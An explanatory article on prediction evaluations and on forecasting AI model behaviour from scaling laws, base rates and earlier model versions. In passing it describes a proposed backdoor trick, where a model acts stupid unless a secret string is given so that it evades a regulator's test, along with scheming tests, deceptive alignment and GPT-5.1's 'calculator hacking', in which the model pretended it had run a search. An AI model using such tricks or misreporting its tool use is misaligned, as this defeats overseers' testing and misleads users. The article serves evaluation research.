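# Scaling laws and behavioural base rates as cheap predictors of AI model behaviour

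## Testing whether a developer can predict its model

In a prediction evaluation, someone forecasts an AI model's results on tests they are not allowed to run, and a judge scores the forecasts against the actual results. The forecaster is often the company that developed the model, but can also be an outside team or a computer program. Each question the forecaster answers, such as whether the model will refuse a given prompt, is a test item. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their behaviour emerges from training on very large amounts of text rather than being written line by line by developers, so a developer can have a record of every number inside a model and still not know how it will respond to a new request.

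Researchers in AI safety proposed these tests as a measure of how well a developer understands its model. Whether they measure that depends on how much a forecaster can get right without understanding the model. Many forecasts can come from a cheap predictor, meaning a rule that uses only observed inputs, outputs, scores or scale and takes little effort to apply. Examples include a curve fitted to the results of smaller models and a count of how often the model did the same thing before.

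### Why forecast a test one could run

A developer tests a model to learn what it will do once the public has it. Running a test is the surest and usually the easiest way to learn that test's result, but deployment involves far more queries than a test does. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will most likely not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will occur about a thousand times in every billion.

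Users also try things that testers never thought of. Alan Chan gives two examples in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post dated 9 April 2024 from GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation). Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, people "jailbroke" it by finding prompts that got round its safeguards. And after the release of the earlier GPT-3, users discovered that it did much better on many tasks if they had it reason in steps. Strong benchmark scores don't guarantee safe answers in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with such scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

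Results on one set of tests can be a poor guide to results on another. In May 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, designed "precursor" tests for abilities that a model would need in order to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, a research note that Apollo rates as less rigorous than a full paper, compares the two and reports that the precursor tests were of limited use in predicting results on the scheming tests.

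More testing helps, but no developer can test every condition, so it needs to know how its results carry over to conditions it did not test, which researchers call generalisation. A prediction evaluation uses hidden tests to represent those untested conditions. A developer that cannot forecast the results of the hidden tests probably cannot forecast its model's behaviour in deployment either. Success on the hidden tests is weaker evidence that it can forecast deployment, because the test writers could only include situations they had thought of.

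### Chan's procedure

Chan describes a hypothetical licensing regime as an example, in which developers of certain high-risk models need a regulator's approval before release. The developer submits its model and the evaluations it has already run. The regulator uses these to build a second set, the test evaluations, which cover the same category of task with a wider variety of inputs. It puts the developer in a monitored environment where the developer cannot run the new tests on the model, describes each test in detail, and asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no. The developer or the regulator then runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the forecasts. If the developer runs them, someone has to make sure that it does not adjust the results to fit its forecasts.

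A developer that gets about half the answers right has done no better than chance. Chan counts this as evidence that the developer understands its model poorly. The regulator might then ask for more extensive evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block deployment until the developer does better. He leaves open which response would be appropriate.

The more closely the hidden tests resemble the initial ones, the better a forecaster will do by simply repeating the old results. Chan suggests varying the inputs, the tools the model may use (such as web search) and even the task itself. For example, if the initial evaluations concern one set of chemical weapons, the hidden ones could concern another.

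The rest of the design limits the forecaster, whom Chan wants to succeed "only because they have gained some insight" into generalisation. Some limits restrict what the forecaster knows. The administrator can describe the hidden tests only in general terms, show some of them and withhold others, or hand over fewer initial results. Chan classes the others as limits on actions, and they cover access to the model, time, and compute, the computing power used to make the forecast. Access is limited because a forecaster with free access could write near-copies of the hidden tests and run those. Chan gives no figures for these limits, and it is not yet known whether a compute cap favours insight over statistics. His one firm condition is that the limits must not be so tight that nobody could forecast even a well-understood model.

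The test's design allows statistical methods. Chan lists scaling laws (fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size) alongside explanations as techniques a developer might use. He suggests that to pass, the developer should beat a reference group, such as an independent control group whose members know only basic facts like the model's size and training compute. Such a group could use a scaling law to predict the model's performance to some extent, which makes it a natural baseline for what statistics alone can achieve.

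Underestimating what a model can do can be more harmful than overestimating it, because the developer may release something dangerous. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to overestimate everything. To counter this, Chan suggests grading the written reasoning as well as the answer, or looking for developers that consistently overestimate across several rounds.

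Chan also raises two doubts about testing developers' predictions. The first is that a developer unsure how its results generalise could just run a wider range of tests instead of forecasting. If those results also looked safe, it might be justified in going ahead even though some of them surprised it. This seems right when tests are easy to run and resemble real use, but much less so when failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. The second doubt is that forecasting skill may hardly vary between developers. If all of them are bad at predicting models, that is worth learning once, but repeating the test for each developer would add little. To address both doubts, Chan suggests that developers experiment with low-stakes prediction evaluations internally, alongside their existing tests, and vary the time, information and compute they allow.

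### Turner's stricter test

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed a much harder version in his 2023 post *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Turner wanted developers to predict those probabilities without running the model. Given a prompt such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", they would have to name the most likely next tokens and estimate the probability of each. A government would supply new prompts for every attempt, and the developers' average error would have to stay within a fixed tolerance. Turner's proposal also barred help from other AI systems unless the developers could predict those systems to the same standard, because they could otherwise train a similar model and copy its answers.

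The test was deliberately strict, because a forecaster can get a yes-or-no answer right in many ways but has far fewer ways to match a whole spread of probabilities on hundreds of varied prompts. Turner thought developers would "probably have to truly understand the model" to pass, a claim that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disputed. Turner admitted that the test might be too hard. Without serious effort, developers probably couldn't pass it even for a toy model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The test could start with a loose tolerance and tighten it over the years. He also considered asking developers to predict only which algorithm the model would write in a coding task, but rejected that as much too easy.

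Readers of the post found ways to cheat. One suggested that a developer could train its model to be very stupid unless a secret string of characters came before the prompt. The government would not have the string, so the developer would only have to predict the stupid version. The reader cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent, and Turner replied that the trick worried him. Another reader noted that developers could tune a model to be predictable on prompts like those in the test and leave it unpredictable on all others, which are the main concern. Chan's procedure is vulnerable to this second trick whenever the developer can guess during training what the hidden tests will look like.

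Turner withdrew his support in two steps. In June 2023 he dropped the claim that passing the test would be enough to justify deploying a powerful model, but kept the test as one tool among others. On 26 March 2024 he added a note that he no longer endorsed the post, because he had stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the scenario in which a model behaves well in training as a means to some other goal. This change of mind about the danger does not settle whether accurate forecasts are evidence of understanding.

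### What a forecast can rest on

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's loss or score to its parameters, training data or compute. Loss is the average penalty a language model receives for the probabilities it gives to the actual next tokens, so lower is better. To get a scaling law, a developer trains a series of small models, plots their losses against their sizes, and fits a smooth curve to the points. Extending the curve forecasts the loss of a much larger model before anyone has built it. The developer doesn't have to look inside any model, and the curve doesn't explain why larger models do better. Researchers also use the term more loosely for curves whose horizontal axis is something other than scale. For example, Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* plots the risk of the most dangerous queries against the number of queries and extends the line to numbers too large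 to test.

A base rate is the frequency of a behaviour in a reference set of earlier prompts or models. If a model has refused 95 of the last 100 requests for help with a burglary, the base rate of refusal is 95%. A forecaster who always predicts refusal will be right about 95% of the time, provided that later requests are like the earlier ones. The 50% accuracy of a coin flip is therefore a very low standard for behaviours that are common or rare. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but that it is unclear how far a capability in one context will translate into another. Someone also has to decide which requests belong in the set, such as whether to include a burglary request written as a poem.

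Mechanistic understanding means knowing the internal computation that produces a behaviour well enough to derive predictions from it. Someone who has watched a thousand sales at a vending machine knows what usually happens when a customer puts in a coin, but studying the coin sensor lets them work out what the machine will do with a foreign coin that nobody has tried. Similarly, a developer would need to find the components inside a language model that detect a harmful request, trace how they lead to a refusal, and work out which rewordings the model will fail to catch. Such a prediction can work even when the new case does not resemble the old ones, as long as the account of the mechanism is correct and covers the parts that matter in the new case.

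### Scoring a probability

Asking forecasters for a probability shows how sure they are, whereas a yes-or-no answer records both 51% and 99% as "yes". The Brier score, one of two standard rules for scoring these probabilities, is their mean squared error, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the model will refuse a prompt, the penalty is 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it refuses and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it complies. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

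The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over the items. The same 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the model refuses and 1.61 if it complies, and a constant 50% scores 0.69. (A language model's loss is the same penalty averaged over tokens.) Under both rules a lower score is better, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The rules differ in the penalty for misplaced certainty, which is at most 1 under the Brier score but has no upper limit under the log score. For example, a forecast of 99.9% gets a log score of 0.001 if it is right and 6.9 if it is wrong.

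A public game shows how much this matters. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2023) asked visitors to his website how likely the launch version of GPT-4 was to answer various questions correctly. On a results page that the site produced for one player, the other players' average log score over the 28 questions works out at about 1.40, twice the 0.69 penalty for answering 50% every time. Their average was better than 0.69 on only two questions, the capital of France and an integration by parts. Players who were usually right could still score this badly if they were overconfident. A player who claimed 99.9% certainty on every question and was right four times in five would have a log score of about 1.38. That player's Brier score would be 0.20, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

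Neither rule takes into account where a probability came from. Suppose a hidden test contains 100 new burglary requests, and the model again refuses 95 of them. A forecaster who writes "95%" beside every prompt gets a Brier score of 0.0475, less than a fifth of the coin-flipper's, and a log score of 0.20, compared with the coin-flipper's 0.69. By Chan's coin-flip standard, this forecaster understands the model well, even though they have only a tally of past refusals, which they could have kept without knowing anything about how the model works.

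## Extrapolating loss and test scores from scale

A developer can count a model's refusals only once the model can respond to requests. When the developer is still planning the model, or has only just started training it, the easiest evidence to get about how it will perform is a scaling law fitted to smaller models. Researchers have had the most success using these laws to forecast loss, and much more mixed results forecasting scores on particular tests.

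### The loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula on which many later scaling laws build:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because nobody can know for certain which word comes next, and it stays the same however large the model gets. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always shrinks its term by the same proportion. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues found, doubling the parameters removes 21% of the parameter term and doubling the data removes 18% of the data term.

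The formula has five unknown constants. To find them, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the final losses. A program then searched for the constants that brought the formula closest to those losses. It measured closeness with the Huber penalty, which counts a large miss less heavily than squaring it would, so that a few odd runs don't distort the whole curve. Because such a search can settle on constants that are only better than nearby values, the researchers started it from a grid of 4,500 points and kept the best result. Once the constants are known, forecasting another model's loss takes only simple arithmetic. The training runs are the expensive part, since, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out, a law in both N and D needs good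 runs across a broad range of pairs.

Chinchilla, for example, is a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. The data term is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. Adding E gives a forecast loss of about 1.94, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 14%. The same constants give 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was more than four times the size of the largest model in the fit, and when DeepMind trained it, it beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

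However, the constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got quite different numbers. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure by reading the position and colour of each dot. One cause of the difference was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical 100 billion tokens. The other was a fault in the original search, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The program averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them, and the resulting values were so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit.

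| Part of Chinchilla's forecast loss | Constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6900 | 1.8172 |
| Parameter term | 0.0835 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.1632 | 0.0752 |
| Total | 1.9367 | 1.9739 |

The totals differ by only 2%, even though the data term is more than twice as large in the original version. Different sets of constants can give nearly the same loss for models close to those in the fit, but their predictions diverge for models further away. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.80 and the corrected ones 1.88, a gap about twice as large. The forecast of 1.80 is below the corrected E of 1.82 (standard error 0.03), which no model of any size should be able to beat. At Chinchilla's compute, the original constants also imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens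 per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind actually used, based on its other two methods.

The original paper also reported a far too narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

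Even a well-fitted curve becomes less reliable the further a forecaster extends it. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and gets worse as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on a collection of runs called Farseer. By that paper's error measure, the Chinchilla formula scored 0.77 inside the fitted range and 2.46 far outside it. The newer formula roughly halved the error inside the range but was hardly better far outside it (2.32). It was clearly better far outside the range only when the fit used less of the data, with an error of 1.57 against the Chinchilla formula's 9.82.

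### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts from a scaling law. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data. It used a simpler law with compute as the only input, L(C) = aC^b + c, and fitted it to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

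OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks in Python. A pass rate can't follow a simple power law indefinitely because it can't rise above 100%, so OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged it over a group of problems, and assumed that this average falls as a power of compute. It fitted this curve to models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The method needs some successes on each problem, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before training finished. The GPT-4 Technical Report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and describes four of the others as almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

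The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a task on which the trend reversed. The task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had been falling as models grew but rose with GPT-4, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have got the direction wrong.

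These results showed that forecasts across a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold gap in compute could work. It is harder to judge from them how often such forecasts work, because OpenAI chose which ones to describe and gave graphs instead of error figures. The company also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside it could repeat the fit.

### From scale to loss to score

Regulators rarely want to know a model's loss on general text. A test such as MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, gives a score that is easier to interpret but harder to extrapolate, partly because a model picks an answer by comparing the options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on the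 wrong options. A larger model may give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller one did and still get the question wrong, because it has raised the probability of a wrong answer even more.

A common solution is to forecast a loss from scale, then a score from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) evaluate this method in detail in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They start with "task loss", a model's loss on the text of the correct answers to one test. They find that task loss follows the same formula as ordinary loss, with different constants for each test.

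The second step fits an S-shaped curve that converts task loss to accuracy. Accuracy is near chance when task loss is high and near 100% when it is very low. For MMLU, the fitted curve flattens out at 26% at high loss, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A task loss of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%, and a loss of 0.62 to 63%. To forecast a large model's accuracy, the researchers put its parameter and token counts into the loss formula, then use the curve to convert the predicted loss to accuracy.

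To fit both steps they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data for each size. The targets were two models from the openly released OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The small models had the same architecture and mix of data as the targets, and training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. The forecasts missed by the following numbers of percentage points:

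| Test | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |

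According to the paper, the method predicts accuracy to within 2 points on four tests, though the error on HellaSwag was 2.1. On the other four tests, the average error was 6.9 points. The ARC forecasts were too low. On ARC-Challenge, the ladder predicted about 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored about 62%. Chan considered underestimates like these the more harmful kind of error.

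Large changes in a test's loss late in training give some warning that its forecast may be unreliable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss changed from one checkpoint (saved copy) to the next over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Tests with larger changes tended to have larger errors in the forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82. The number of questions in a test seems to matter too. OpenBookQA has only 500, while MMLU has 14,042. Using less compute for the ladder also risks larger errors. Cutting it from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

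Two choices made the task easier. The researchers left out two other tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisy. They also scored each option separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Most people would show the model all the options and ask for a letter, but small models can only guess in that format, so the ladder's scores show no trend to fit. To forecast MMLU scores in the letter format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the target models themselves, taken up to about halfway through training for the smaller target and a quarter of the way through for the larger. A forecast made that late is much less useful to a developer deciding what to train.

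### One step, or a learned curve

Each step of a two-step forecast adds its own error, and a small error in the loss can become a large one in the score. Bhagia and colleagues saw this with an intermediate loss that also took the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On MMLU, switching to this loss raised the forecast error from under 1 point to about 10.

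In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predict test accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. Their law is −log Q = A/C^α, where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. It is close to the law OpenAI used for HumanEval and has only two constants to fit for each test, A and α. The Apple researchers ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

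They report a mean relative error of 1.96% for the one-step law, compared with 6.35% and 6.67% for two versions of the two-step method on the same runs. (A relative error of 2% on a score of 50% is 1 percentage point.) The paper describes these figures as averages over all its benchmarks, but 1.96% is exactly the mean of five rows in its detailed table, all of them multiple-choice tests (the two ARC sets, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). The mean over all twelve benchmarks is 4.72%, or about 2 percentage points. The error was 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems. So the one-step law probably beats the two-step method on multiple-choice tests, but its advantage on maths and code is unproven.

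Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from scale, and found it less robust than using two steps. Their one-step formula had seven constants, which they fitted to the final results of just 16 models, and the fitted formula for CommonsenseQA did not depend on model size. Krajewski and colleagues fitted fewer constants to many more runs. They also extrapolated much less far than Bhagia and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter OLMo model used about 30 times the compute of the entire ladder, so the error figures in the two papers are not directly comparable.

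A third approach is to train a neural network to predict progress curves. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network on the records of 144 public training runs, each with results on 66 tests at many points in the run. The network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to a sample of text, and predicts accuracy over the rest of the run. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-curves, even though the S-curves were given the true later losses. The network also produces a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

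About nine-tenths of the improvement came from feeding the accuracies already observed into a flexible model, and the rest came from the text probabilities. This limits the method's use in a prediction evaluation, because the network needs scores on the same tests from early in the run, which a developer facing hidden tests wouldn't have.

Hu and colleagues also calculate how well a forecaster would do by always guessing the average accuracy from the training data for each test, a comparison that most papers in this area lack. On MMLU this constant guess had a mean error of 3.9 points, the S-curve 3.6 and the network 2.0, so the S-curve was barely better than ignoring scale completely. On HellaSwag the constant guess missed by 6.6 points and the network by 0.5, so the network's forecasts there were highly informative.

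### Tasks that do not follow the curve

All of these error figures come from tests that the researchers selected. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. They plotted the score on each test against the models' loss on validation data, a separate body of text, and counted the test as predictable if the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) were predictable.

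They sorted the other 28 tests into five irregular patterns. Under inverse scaling, the score gets worse as the loss improves. Under nonmonotonic scaling, the score changes direction, for example rising and then falling. On noisy tests, the score improves overall, but the points scatter too widely to support a forecast. On trendless tests, loss and score have no visible relation. Under breakthrough scaling, models score near chance until some point and then improve quickly. This pattern is especially awkward for safety because a developer whose small models are all on the flat part of the curve would see no sign of the coming jump.

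Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend could depend on choices that seem unimportant, such as which validation data is used to measure loss, even when the models and their test scores stay the same. Gadre's group had trained some models on web text called C4 and others on a collection called RedPajama. With loss measured on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one set of validation data and the C4 models looked better with the other.

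The experimental setup also mattered. Ten of the tests appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, which used some of the same training data, and three of the ten showed different trends there. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in Gadre's results but none in Magnusson's, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range to show one. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

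The 39% counts one kind of curve in one collection of models, so it does not measure the share of all tests that anyone could ever forecast. The S-curve in the two-step method could fit some breakthrough tests, provided a few of the small models had already reached the rising part. Lourie and colleagues say they relied on data from two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better ways of measuring and fitting might overcome the problems.

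The later papers are partly attempts to do that. Krajewski and colleagues present their one-step law as a challenge to the claim of unreliability and cite Lourie's paper as an example of that claim. But their evidence comes from new training runs and twelve popular benchmarks, and they did not show that the 28 irregular tests become regular under their law. They also say the law holds for a fixed mix of training data, and only above a minimum amount of compute that differs from test to test. Below that minimum, the fits can be brittle. These conditions are compatible with what Lourie and colleagues found.

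Hu and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the 39% paper, now argue that the failures came from curves that were too simple. Their network handles varied shapes better, and it beat the S-curves on 13 tests that were not in its training data. On BoolQ, though, it missed by 5.3 points on average, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the average. A more flexible curve clearly helps, but a forecaster would still have to check any of these methods on the test in question, or a very similar one, before relying on it.

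### Averages and single items

All the forecasts so far are of averages over many questions. The ladder's MMLU forecast for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was off by only 0.6 points, but the model got about half of the 14,042 questions wrong, and the curve did not predict which ones. Average scores can change smoothly with scale even when scores on individual questions are erratic, because the ups and downs partly cancel. OpenAI noted that performance on a single HumanEval problem sometimes got worse with scale, although the average over a group of problems improved steadily.

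Prediction evaluations often ask about single items, and scaling laws help much less with those. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that its model will get 70% of a test right. If the evaluation asks about each question separately, the developer can only use this knowledge to predict 70% for every one. Its Brier score would be 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time. Sorting the questions by difficulty, as OpenAI did, helps. If the developer also knew that the model would get 95% of the easier half right and 45% of the harder half, its score would improve to about 0.15. That knowledge comes from how smaller models did on the same questions, and it still doesn't explain why the model fails on a particular one.

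The formulas can't explain the results they predict, because their only inputs are quantities such as parameters, tokens, compute and loss. Two models with the same size and amount of data get the same forecast, whatever the data contained. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on general knowledge still rose with compute, but scores on code and maths stayed at the level of guessing. Someone could have expected this from knowing what was in C4, but not from the original data mix's curve alone. Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why their law takes the form it does.

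Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to models straight after the main phase of training. Developers then train a model further to follow instructions and to prefer certain kinds of answer, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that this can change test scores in ways their law does not cover. Whether a model refuses a request for help with a burglary depends heavily on that later training, so a curve fitted before it predicts refusals poorly. Most published successes also come from forecasting within a single training recipe, and Bhagia and colleagues note that pooling models from different families makes forecasts for any one family less accurate.

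## Predicting a new model from related models

A developer can rarely forecast refusals from a loss curve, but it usually has an earlier version of the model and a record of its behaviour. The simplest forecast is that the next version will behave like the last. The developer can make this forecast without knowing why the model refuses some requests and grants others. It should work when the developer changes little between versions, and fail when it changes the training recipe or adds a new safety method, such as one that teaches the model to refuse requests it used to grant.

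### The last version as a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this rule in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, in 20 categories such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. As a baseline, they used the rates for the preceding model, GPT-5.2. They compared this baseline with deployment simulation, which requires much more computation. They took real conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies.

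The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score (a form of log score) was no better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less. Copying the last version's rates was therefore a strong baseline overall, even though more than half of the rates changed substantially from one release to the next. However, this baseline always predicts no change, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common.

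Even the old model's rate is hard to establish. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI updated its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during deployments, which may explain some of this variation.

The rule needs a previous rate, so it can't predict behaviour that no earlier version showed. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment and found that an automated audit of the replies would have caught this. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, far below the actual 35.2. Simulation also requires running the new model on realistic prompts, which Chan's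 limits on access are meant to restrict.

On capability tests, the previous model's score is usually too low as a prediction of the new model's score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small models with public parameters. In five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. A forecaster could add a typical gain to the old score, but gains vary so widely that the forecast would still be very uncertain.

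### Observational scaling laws

A single predecessor gives a forecaster only one point of comparison, but developers have released hundreds of models that anyone can test. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used these models to build scaling laws without training any themselves. The models are hard to compare by compute alone because they come from different families (groups of models that one developer built with a shared recipe, differing mainly in size or version), and one family may need far more compute than another to reach the same score.

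They began with a table that had a row for each of 77 models, from 21 families, and a column for each of eight tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. All were base models, which have been through the main phase of training but not the later training to follow instructions.

Next they reduced the columns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the columns that capture the most variation between rows. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to maths and code, and the third to programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%, so three numbers per model could replace eight scores with little loss.

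They then related the components to compute within each family:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

S is the model's set of components and C is its training compute. The slope θ_f and intercept ν_f are specific to family f and reflect how efficiently its training recipe turns compute into capability. For the first component, the fitted lines had an R² above 0.9, so compute accounted for over 90% of its variation within a family.

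The last step is a curve from the components to the task that the forecaster cares about:

score = σ(β · S + α)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The method's central assumption is that the weights β and the constant α are the same for every family. Two models with the same components should therefore do equally well on the target task, however much compute each took to train.

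To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and forecast the other 30. They chose four tasks, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump with scale. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many models below the original limit were already nearly perfect. Forecasts based on the components were much more accurate than those based on training compute. With so many models, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves, and Ruan and colleagues could often forecast the rise from models that were only slightly better than chance. This is encouraging for forecasting tasks that follow the breakthrough pattern Lourie and colleagues described, although a forecaster still needs some models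 that have started to improve.

The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well. This is stronger evidence than a test on existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the results.

The researchers also tested predictions for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. On each of two agent benchmarks, they held out the best tenth of the models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 on the other. They predicted all three results accurately from weaker models, though three results are a very small sample. A compute curve could not have predicted GPT-4's results, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training compute.

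These forecasts used the new model's own scores on ordinary tests to predict its score on a harder one. That suits Chan's procedure, in which the developer already has the initial evaluation results. A developer that hasn't trained the model yet has to estimate the model's components from a line fitted to several other models in its family.

### Sharing slopes between families

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced that requirement to one model. Sloth stands for "skills scaling laws". Like the components above, its skills are a few hidden quantities that explain scores on many tests. Each skill follows a formula in the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

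skill = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N)(log D)

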